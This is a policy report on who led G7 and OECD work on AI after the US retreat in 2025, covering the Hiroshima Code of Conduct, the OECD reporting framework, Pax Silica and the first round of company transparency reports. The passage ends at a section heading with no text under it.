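# Who led G7 and OECD work on AI after the United States pulled back in 2025

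## The G7, the OECD and the American role in their AI work before 2025

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are groups of mostly wealthy democracies. Between 2019 and 2024, their members agreed on some of the first international standards for artificial intelligence, including the OECD AI Principles and the G7's Code of Conduct for organisations developing the most advanced systems. The United States helped negotiate these texts and is home to most of the leading AI companies. The US administration that took office in January 2025 stopped promoting this work, but the country remained a member of both groups.

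Club-based governance is rule-making by a small group of like-minded states rather than by a body open to all. Such clubs have few resources of their own, so after January 2025 it was unclear whether Japan, Canada, France, the European Union (EU) or the United Kingdom would provide what the US government no longer did.

### How the two clubs decide

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group has no treaty or permanent secretariat and operates by consensus, as the Government of Canada explains in *Canada and the G7*. Each member country chairs the group for a year in turn, but the EU never does. The chair sets the priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and organises the ministers' meetings. It also provides the resources for the group's work, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign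 Affairs in *France's action in the G7* (2026). The work results in a communiqué, declaration or statement, which has political weight but no legal force.

The chair sets the G7's agenda, but every other member must agree to the group's conclusions. The chair changes every year. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States is due to take it in 2027. A three-year AI project therefore has to continue through two changes of chair.

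The OECD is a much larger and more formal institution than the G7. Twenty states signed its founding treaty in Paris in December 1960, and it now has 38 members. Its decisions are made by a Council with one representative from each member and one from the EU. Below the Council, more than 300 committees and other bodies bring together national officials and outside specialists, and a Secretariat of more than 3,500 people does the research and drafting, by the OECD's own count. The Digital Policy Committee handles AI and set up a Working Party on AI Governance in 2022.

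Under Article 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), each member has one vote, and the Council acts by "mutual agreement of all the Members". A member can abstain without blocking the others, but the resulting act does not apply to it. The Council can pass binding decisions and non-binding recommendations. The AI Principles are a recommendation, so governments that adhere to them make a political commitment to do their best.

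Retrenchment is a cut in the money, staff, political backing or membership that a state gives to an international body. A member must give twelve months' notice to leave the OECD, but can leave the G7 by no longer attending. It can also retrench less conspicuously. In the G7, it can object to a sentence until the others drop it, or leave a subject off the programme in its year as chair. At the OECD, it can withhold agreement in the Council, abstain, send fewer and more junior officials to the committees that do the drafting, or hold back its contributions, which the organisation depends on. The OECD Convention gives staff some protection by forbidding them to take instructions from any government, but the Council, in which every member government sits, approves their budget.

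### From the OECD principles to the Hiroshima Process

The OECD began work on AI in 2016. In May 2018 its digital committee agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 people from governments, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, the committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. The text has five principles for everyone involved with AI, covering inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. It also makes five recommendations on national policy and international co-operation. A month later the leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from it.

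The first Trump administration supported all this. It had worked with the OECD on the principles, as Next TV reported in *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*, and 42 countries, including the United States, approved them. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Fiona Alexander (2019) explained the reasoning of her agency in the Commerce Department. OECD members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, she wrote, so the United States could use the organisation to promote a "pro-innovation agenda". American support was therefore likely to last as long as the texts served that agenda.

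Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2018 as a body to guide the responsible adoption of AI. The United States was the only G7 member to hold out, arguing that too much attention to regulation would slow American innovation. It joined in May 2020, after about a year of negotiation and a change in the partnership's scope. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said his side had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", in an interview quoted in the Daily Excelsior's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. He conceded that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but said it joined this one partly as a check on Chinese uses of AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat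 from China*. GPAI started in June 2020 with the 15 members listed in its *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and the OECD hosted its secretariat. GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work in 2024.

The Hiroshima Process began under Japan's G7 presidency. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in co-operation with the OECD and GPAI. The OECD first sent the members a questionnaire. Its report on the answers, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, helped to structure the talks, and digital ministers endorsed the report on 7 September. On 30 October the leaders welcomed guiding principles and the Code of Conduct, and in the same statement (G7, 2023) they called on developers of advanced AI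 to commit to applying the Code. On 1 December ministers endorsed the whole package as a "Comprehensive Policy Framework".

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 voluntary actions. Developers should:

- identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release
- look for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use
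- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do
- share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers
- publish their policies for governance and risk management
- secure their systems, including the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- help users to identify AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks
- put research on safety and societal risks first
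- direct AI at problems such as climate change and global health
- support international technical standards
- protect personal data and intellectual property

The first action lists dangers to test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

Two features of the text made it easier to agree on this fairly demanding list in under six months. Each jurisdiction may apply the actions in its own way, so governments could sign whether or not they wanted legislation. The Code also stays close to what the members were already doing, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa observe in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The governments left one substantial task for later. They promised in the Code to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations carried out the actions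 they had endorsed.

### The Trento request and the 2024 pilot

Italy took up that promise. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), which digital and industry ministers issued from Verona and Trento on 15 March, committed them to finding ways, with the OECD's support, to monitor how organisations apply the Code. The monitoring would cover only organisations that had chosen to commit to the Code. Leaders repeated the commitment at their summit in Apulia in June. The OECD then drafted a questionnaire for organisations and tested it over the summer.

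Twenty organisations took part in the pilot, from five G7 countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Canada) and five others (Spain, Switzerland, Israel, Denmark and the Netherlands). None came from France or from Italy, although Italy was running the exercise. The pilot opened on 9 July according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), but on 19 July according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). It closed on 6 September.

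Participants liked the questionnaire's coverage and its close fit with the Code, and complained mostly about the work of filling it in. Fourteen of the 20 wanted repetitive questions merged, 13 wanted freer formatting and 12 wanted clearer instructions. Nine asked for explanations of terms, including "advanced AI systems" and "significant incidents". Six wanted a better match with other voluntary schemes, such as the commitments companies had already made to the White House. Six asked how others would use and share their answers, and four of these worried about having to publish confidential or commercially sensitive information.

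Those four matter more than their number suggests. The G7 kept the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be candid, but it expected to make later reports public. The respondents included universities, research institutes and consultancies that check other firms' compliance, as well as companies that build AI. The pilot is quite good evidence of whether the form worked, but it provides very little evidence of whether a large developer would fill it in publicly.

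At Cernobbio in October, ministers aimed to advance the framework by the end of the year. It opened on 7 February 2025, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. By then Canada held the G7 presidency and Donald Trump was US president again. The Italian presidency had planned voluntary reports and a brand to identify the organisations that took part. The French foreign ministry has since described the result in stronger terms, as a mechanism to "certify" those who apply the Code successfully.

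### What Washington supplied

Canada and France started GPAI, Japan started the Hiroshima Process, and the monitoring work began under Italy's G7 presidency. In these years the United States did less to start such efforts than to make them influential.

The most visible American contribution was political backing. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety pledges from leading AI companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* states that the pledges were meant to support Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process and that the administration had consulted 20 other governments about them. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on the day the G7 issued the Code. American negotiators had also worked on the OECD principles and reshaped GPAI before the United States joined it. The United States also paid its assessed contribution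 to the OECD, the share of the core budget that each member owes.

The companies were the hardest American contribution to replace. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), published by the privacy group EPIC, lists the seven firms that made the July 2023 pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven are American. The US government drew up the list, which would naturally favor American firms, so it does not measure the American share of the industry. Still, a code for advanced AI that these seven ignored would have applied to few other important developers.

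### Five tests of leadership

Leading can mean setting the agenda, getting all members to accept a text, paying for the work, bringing in companies, or being able to make companies act. A state can lead in some of these ways and not others, and this happened often after 2025.

A state sets the agenda when other members put time and officials into a subject because it asked them to. Japan did this with AI in 2023, when chairing the G7 gave it the opportunity. Italy continued the work in 2024, when Japan no longer controlled the programme, and that is a better sign of Japan's success than what happened during its own year as chair.

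Canada and France eventually brought every G7 member into GPAI, but in exchange they accepted a body that could not set standards or make policy, as the last government to sign had wanted. Unanimous support for a later G7 text may also reflect concessions by its sponsors.

Funding is easy to overlook because the G7 appears to cost little. In 2024 Italy, as chair, had to find the resources for the group's own work. The OECD drafted the questionnaire and ran the pilot. It depends on assessed contributions and on voluntary ones, which are extra sums that governments and other donors give, usually for a named project. A member leads in funding if it keeps such work going after its term as chair ends or when another member pays less.

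The clearest early example of bringing companies in is Inflection AI, an American firm and one of the seven that made pledges to the White House. It endorsed the G7 Code on the day it came out. Its blog post *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* gave as a main reason that the Code built on those pledges and extended them beyond the United States. A blog post commits a company to little, but this one shows that at least one developer came to support the G7's text through its earlier pledges to the White House.

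Neither the G7 nor the OECD can force a company to do anything. Only a government or a union of states with legal power over the company, and the will to use it, can do that. When the G7 published its voluntary Code in October 2023, the EU was finalising its AI Act, a binding law with financial consequences, as VentureBeat noted in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. A developer could decline the Code and lose only goodwill, but it would have to comply with the Act to sell in Europe.

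## What the United States left, kept and set up instead in 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as one of 78 revoked items. Trump justified the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, and gave no reason specific to AI.

Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that aim. They had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and 180 days to write an action plan.

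The new order contains nothing about the G7, the OECD or the Code of Conduct. The revocation still affected them, because it ended the Biden order's instruction to the State Department to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. But Trump had not renounced the G7's texts, and companies were still free to follow the Code.

### The Paris summit

The United States first presented its new policy at a major international event at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France hosted with India on 10 and 11 February. The summit was part of a series that began in Britain in 2023, and its guest list was much wider than the G7's. Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day, four days after the OECD opened its reporting framework to companies. He said that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times,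 2025).

The full speech was less isolationist than that line suggests. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), which was posted after its grammar was corrected with software, shows that Vance said the United States did not want to act alone and invited other governments to follow its approach. He wanted international rules that would help the technology develop, and a voluntary code could in principle meet that condition. He mentioned neither the G7 nor the OECD. His complaints were mostly about binding European laws, including the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the EU's data protection regulation. He warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

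France put a mild declaration to the summit. Its signatories called for "global reflection" on safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and the protection of consumers and intellectual property, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories in *France's AI Action Summit*. China signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

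Washington declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. That account is second-hand, but it fits Vance's speech and the January orders.

The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that he found it difficult to see what the government disagreed with. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

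Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States, but a British government spokesman told reporters, "This is not about the U.S." (Newsday). Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes the theory that Britain was trying to avoid American tariffs, but gives reason to doubt it and points to domestic policy instead. Britain's stated complaint was that the declaration did too little on governance and security, and a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated it five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. That complaint is nearly the opposite of the reported American one, so the two countries' refusals are poor evidence that Britain had joined an American camp.

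President Macron answered Vance in his closing address, after the vice president had left. According to DW, Macron also wanted to cut red tape but still saw a need for regulation.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) finally dealt with the two clubs by name. The relevant passage, in a chapter on diplomacy and security, is about countering Chinese influence. It lists the OECD, the G7, the G20, the United Nations and two technical bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, among the organisations that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI. The White House supported co-operation between like-minded countries, but complained that too many of these efforts had:

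- called for burdensome regulation
- promoted cultural agendas through vague "codes of conduct"
- come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance

These complaints fit some of the bodies better than others. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so the worry about Chinese companies applies better to the telecommunication union. The remark about codes of conduct fits the G7 best, although the plan does not mention the Hiroshima Code. The part of that Code closest to a cultural agenda is perhaps the request to direct AI at problems such as climate change and global health.

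The White House did not propose leaving any of these organisations. It told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in them to argue for innovation and American values and against authoritarian influence. American officials would therefore continue to take part in G7 and OECD work, but with instructions to oppose some of what their predecessors had helped to write.

The plan has much more detail on exports. The White House wanted to sell the "full AI technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies, and American development and export-credit agencies would help arrange the deals. Allies would also have to match American export controls on chips. If they sold rivals goods that American firms were barred from selling,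 Washington could respond with secondary tariffs or with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

The administration still asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to work with developers on testing the most advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The first action in the G7 Code covers much the same risks, but under the plan an American agency would work directly with the companies, and the plan did not ask them to report publicly through the OECD.

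### The ledger

| Left | Kept | Set up instead |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order (20 January 2025) | OECD membership and a vote in its Council | Technology deal with the UK (September 2025) |
| The instruction in that order to promote company commitments abroad | G7 membership, with the presidency due in 2027 | Science and technology memorandum with Japan (October 2025) |
| The Paris declaration (11 February 2025) | The G7's 2023 principles and Code, which neither the January orders nor the Action Plan renounced | Programme to export American AI (July 2025) |
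| Support for "codes of conduct" that the White House considered vague (July 2025) | A part in new G7 texts, including the Kananaskis leaders' statement on AI (June 2025) | Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition (December 2025) |

The United States kept its seats in the G7 and the OECD, so it could still delay new texts in both. In January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations, but the OECD was not among them. IDDRI, a French research institute, argues that the United States stays in the remaining bodies on its own terms.

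The first deals in the right-hand column were with single allies. Britain signed one during Trump's state visit in September, covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, but the United States suspended it in December because of a trade dispute. Japan signed its memorandum after Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae met Trump in October, along with two others on critical minerals and shipbuilding. The two governments welcomed all three in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025), dated 11 December.

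Pax Silica followed the next day in Washington. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) gives the same list and notes that the declaration is non-binding. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, according to Asia Times.

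Only three of Pax Silica's seven founders belong to the G7. Canada, which chaired the G7 that year, attended as an observer, as did the EU and the OECD, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*. That account wrongly omits Israel from the signatories. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state behind the initiative, compared it to the G7.

The declaration has little in common with the Hiroshima Process. Its signatories want to co-operate on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models, to screen investments, and to protect sensitive technology. They call trustworthy AI systems "essential" to their security and prosperity, but do not ask developers to test models, share information about incidents or publish anything. A government could consistently sign the declaration and continue with the G7 Code.

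The coalition grew quickly. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. At a second summit in June, 35 countries signed a separate text that is closer to the G7's subject. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and aims for a "pro-growth" environment in which companies can test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI.

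In *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the regulatory news service MLex summarised this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The declaration's wording is softer and contains no criticism of strict rules and no commitment to repeal any law.

Practical results came more slowly. After the June summit, Bean found few results beyond that statement in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. He pointed to a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise ports and customs, starting in Panama. Bean works at the think tank ORF America and broadly supports the initiative, which makes his assessment more convincing.

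### Retrenchment or a change of venue?

Some observers concluded that the United States was giving up leadership. Worldcrunch's *Why The Paris AI Summit Was Far More About Politics Than Technology* described the refusal in Paris as another rejection of multilateralism. Two foreign-policy institutes responded similarly to the Action Plan. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that countries worried about their sovereignty may find free Chinese models more attractive than a contract with an American supplier. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* finds that the White House mostly treated partners as potential buyers or obstacles. A second Atlantic Council analysis calls governance the layer of the AI industry where the United States is weakest.

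The left-hand column supports this view, and so does the fact that the plan doesn't propose what the G7 or the OECD should do next on AI. Leadership in the two groups had meant committing officials and political capital as well as voting, and the 2025 documents direct American effort elsewhere.

Others saw a deliberate move to formats that Washington could control. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the Paris speech as an offer of partnership that Europe could still accept. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes an attempt to rebuild American alliances on mutual technological leverage instead of shared values. An article published by WITA, a Washington trade association, more bluntly describes an effort to organise the world's technology around chokepoints under American control.

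Pax Silica is the best evidence for this second view. The State Department convenes it, and the United States sits at the centre of what Bean calls a hub-and-spoke model, with a general declaration and separate deals with each partner. Unlike the G7, it does not pass its chair to another country every January. American ideas also gained support in a forum Washington did not run, the next global AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk considered close to the Trump administration's position. The Hiroshima Code is also voluntary, so by that standard it should have been acceptable to Washington too.

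The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of leadership. The United States kept trying to lead on chips, exports and the choice of suppliers, and by mid-2026 many governments supported it. It did not move the G7's work on company disclosure to another body. Pax Silica has no equivalent of the reporting framework, and the testing centre in the Commerce Department answers to only one government. "Retrenchment" is therefore a fair description of US political backing for the AI work of the G7 and the OECD, though not of US membership, and it is misleading as a description of American AI diplomacy as a whole.

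### What the deals meant for allies

The new arrangements gave allies more to lose by annoying the United States. A government that relies on American chips, models and investment may hesitate to regulate the companies that supply them, and Vance had said in Paris that the United States would resent such rules. When the United States suspended the British deal, it showed that it was willing to hold up technology co-operation over an unrelated dispute.

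This pressure affects binding law more than voluntary reporting. Japan, a founder of Pax Silica, could still promote the Hiroshima Process because nothing in the declaration prevented it. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) describes the coalition as co-operation among like-minded countries on supply chains, a narrower purpose than a new order for AI. Signing was evidently compatible with wanting to depend less on the United States, since the European Commission presented its signature as a contribution to the EU's own technological sovereignty, shortly after adopting a package of measures to that end.

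Britain's position was more awkward. Twycross had written that any British AI law must fit "a broader global approach to AI security". If that approach needed American support, the administration's hostility to international rules gave the British government a reason to delay legislation.

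## The first round of company reports, 2025

After the Trump administration dropped its support for voluntary codes abroad, American companies could still follow the G7's Code of Conduct and report on it publicly through the OECD's framework. Twenty-five organisations, including six large American technology companies, filed reports between February and December 2025. By the day the framework opened, all six had promised to take part, so their reports are only limited evidence that the Hiroshima Process could work without the US government's support.

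### How the reporting worked

G7 members finished their talks on the questionnaire for companies by 23 December 2024, four weeks before Trump took office, according to the Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024). The OECD opened the online form on 7 February 2025 and asked for the first reports by 15 April, after which it accepted reports at any time.

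An organisation could file a report under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) if it was based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or any other jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI Principles. Companies could take part even if they only used advanced models in their products and did not build them, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a joint study by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues also point out that up to 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, had joined Japan's Friends Group in support of the Hiroshima Process, but their companies could not file.

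The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks (8 questions)
- managing risks and securing information (8)
- public reporting on advanced AI systems (5)
- governance within the organisation and the handling of incidents (8)
- ways for users to recognise AI systems and AI-generated content (2)
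- research and investment in safety and societal risks (4)
- benefits for people and the world (4)

Nearly all the questions are open-ended, and some have several parts. The question on information security has five, which cover the protection of model weights and the detection of threats from a company's own staff. Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, has a yes-or-no field. The form has no page limit, and the OECD estimates that it takes three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily a company can gather the information.

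A company enters its answers online and confirms that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the report in full under the company's name. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. Companies can pass the completeness check by writing "not applicable", as several did.

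Organisations that submit a report appear on a public list under a Hiroshima Process brand. The OECD states that it does not endorse the practices of listed companies or certify that they comply with the Code. It can remove an organisation that has not reported for more than a year, ignores a request for further information, gives false information or acts inconsistently with its report. Staff do not look for false statements, so an outsider would probably have to find one before the OECD could remove an organisation for it.

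### Who filed and who stayed away

The OECD's register for 2025 has 25 reports, of which nine are Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany have two each, and Denmark, India, Israel, Korea and Romania have one each.

| Country | February to May 2025 | October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank | ABEJA, Hitachi |
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, West Lake | Amazon |
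| Canada | TELUS, TELUS Digital | None |
| Germany | Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai | None |
| Denmark | None | Milestone |
| India | None | Infosys |
| Israel | AI21 | None |
| Korea | Fayston Preparatory School | None |
| Romania | MGOIT | None |

The first 19 reports appeared together in the spring, when the OECD celebrated them in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By then all the large American filers except Amazon had reported.

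Not all of the 25 organisations that filed were developers of advanced AI. The filers included a Korean school, a German consultancy and several telecommunications companies. The seventh American organisation, West Lake, is a research and education service with fewer than ten employees. In an appendix, Bogen and colleagues classify 18 of the 24 organisations that had filed by late November as large (at least 250 employees). Three of the other six had fewer than ten employees.

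No organisation in France, Italy or the United Kingdom, all G7 members, filed a report. Four reports came from the EU, two of them from organisations with fewer than ten employees. European governments had not persuaded their leading AI companies to join this first round of Hiroshima Process reporting.

The American companies that did not file reports included Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, Elon Musk's xAI, the chip designer Nvidia, and Apple. Meta's absence is the most striking because it had helped design the questionnaire. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists it among 17 organisations that took part in the task force, along with the American data company Databricks and the French developer Mistral. Fewer than half of the 17 filed reports in 2025.

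The earlier pledges to the White House were a slightly better predictor of which companies would report. Seven companies made those pledges in July 2023, and five of them filed a report under the G7 framework. Meta and Inflection did not, although Inflection had endorsed the Code early on.

Bogen and colleagues sought out organisations that knew about the framework but had not filed a report. They heard that small companies lacked the staff to complete the form, and that some specialised companies thought it was meant for developers of large general-purpose models. Neither reason explains why Meta did not file, since it is a large company that develops such models.

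### When the companies committed

The earliest dated record of the companies' pledges appears to be the OECD's (2025) launch announcement of 7 February, which named 13 companies that had "already pledged" to complete the questionnaire. They were the six large American companies and seven Japanese ones. *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), published the same day by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the same seven Japanese companies.

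The companies may well have decided to file before Trump took office. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division had all worked on the task force, and the OECD said some of the largest developers had played an important part in the 2024 pilot. But Italy's December 2024 announcement named no companies that had agreed to file, so the pledges could date from the end of the Biden administration or from Trump's first 18 days in office. Either way, the companies made them before Vance's speech in Paris and months before the White House criticised "codes of conduct" in its Action Plan.

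Every large American company that filed in the first round had pledged by the launch, and the only other American filer was West Lake. The round therefore included no large American developer that the G7 or the OECD recruited after the new administration had made its views clear. This makes it a much weaker test of whether the G7 could bring in companies without American backing.

All 13 companies kept their pledge to fill in the voluntary form, although such a pledge is easy to abandon and Vance's speech gave the American companies a convenient excuse. Five of the American companies filed between 15 and 18 April. Amazon's report is dated 31 October, more than six months after the target date and three months after the Action Plan. By then it could probably have let the matter drop without much notice. The administration had not told the companies to stop, and they evidently did not think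 its dislike of such codes required them to.

Japan had the best recruitment record in this round. All seven companies on its ministry's list filed by late April, and Hitachi and ABEJA followed in November. The ministry's announcement suggests that officials had canvassed Japanese companies before the launch, but the register cannot show how much this affected any one company's decision to file. Japan's success was also mostly with domestic companies, over which its government had the most influence.

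### Why companies took part

Most of what is known about the companies' motives comes from interviews by researchers at three Japanese universities, reported in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). The researchers approached all 19 organisations that had filed by the end of April. Eleven agreed to talk, of which seven were Japanese and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews took place online in April and May and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke anonymously as individuals rather than as official representatives.

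On 3 June the researchers discussed the results in Tokyo with Japanese officials, academics and most of the interviewees. A later interview with Anthropic brought the number of participating companies to 12, according to *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), by the University of Tokyo's EMA Lab.

These companies are not typical of the whole round, because the original 11 were all large and had all pledged before the launch to report. The interviews are therefore useful for understanding the early supporters, but not for understanding why smaller organisations joined or why other large developers stayed away. The researchers also kept the answers anonymous, so readers cannot separate the American companies' motives from those of the Japanese companies.

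Companies had different readers in mind. Ema and colleagues identify five audiences:

- international bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, with which companies wanted to show that they followed emerging norms
- national and regional policymakers, whose trust they wanted and whose future rules they hoped to influence
- business customers and technical partners, who need details of testing and risk controls before they sign a contract
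- the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs
- the company's own employees

Customers are perhaps the most obvious reason for a company to publish a report. A company that sells AI to other companies has to answer their questions about risk anyway, and a public report can answer many of them at once. It can also clarify who is responsible if something goes wrong. Companies with mostly business customers still found the form awkward, because they were used to giving such information to clients privately rather than explaining it to the public.

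Many interviewees also valued the internal work that filing required. To complete the form, legal, technical and management staff had to agree on who was responsible for what, and in doing so they examined their own procedures. Several Japanese companies found this co-ordination difficult, while some other companies mainly rearranged material they had already published. The benefit probably depended on how much a company had already written down. For a company with a large safety team and many published policies, filing took little effort but was also less likely to change anything.

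The framework's overlap with regulation also attracted companies. While refining the questionnaire in late 2024, the G7 planned to compare it with existing reporting schemes so that companies would not have to do the same work twice. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) notes "significant overlap in core expectations" between the frameworks the company had worked with, including on risk assessment and incident reporting. Microsoft also wrote that it was filing to fulfil its voluntary commitments, which fits the earlier pledge. Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, welcomed a common format in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), partly because it could make different countries' rules easier to reconcile.

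MLex reported in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they governed AI. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to apply EU rules worldwide because they cannot afford to leave the European market. If a company must prepare much of the same information for European regulators, a voluntary report takes little extra work. The EU may therefore have helped the Hiroshima Process more through its binding AI Act than through any effort to recruit companies, although the reports do not show that any company filed because of the Act.

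Few of these motives depended on the US government. Only one of the five audiences, national policymakers, could include the Trump administration, and companies also had to consider governments in Tokyo, Brussels and elsewhere. This helps explain why the American pledges survived the change of policy.

### What the companies disclosed

The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), on 25 September. It compares, theme by theme, the answers in the 20 reports that organisations had filed by the end of May. A later OECD page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, wrongly implies that the analysis covers all 25 reports.

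The larger technology companies described more advanced ways of evaluating risk and paid more attention to dangers for society as a whole, according to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Developers of the most capable models had set thresholds of dangerous ability at which they would add safeguards. Many organisations also used red teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave badly.

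Other practices were less developed. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some larger companies were trying out watermarks and other technical ways to mark AI-generated content. Organisations worked with governments and universities more often than with civil society groups.

Microsoft's 60-page report, the longest of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied, shows how much a company could disclose if it wanted to. Microsoft listed three abilities that trigger extra checks on a model: serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious help with cyberattacks, and expert-level work without human direction, including AI research. It said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk in these areas that it could not sufficiently reduce. It also admitted that methods for evaluating AI were immature and that many common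 benchmarks were poor guides to behaviour in real use.

This is more informative than a general promise to be responsible, and outsiders can later compare it with what Microsoft does. But most of it describes policy. To judge whether the policy works, readers would need to know how particular models performed in the tests and how Microsoft responded.

### Unverified and hard to compare

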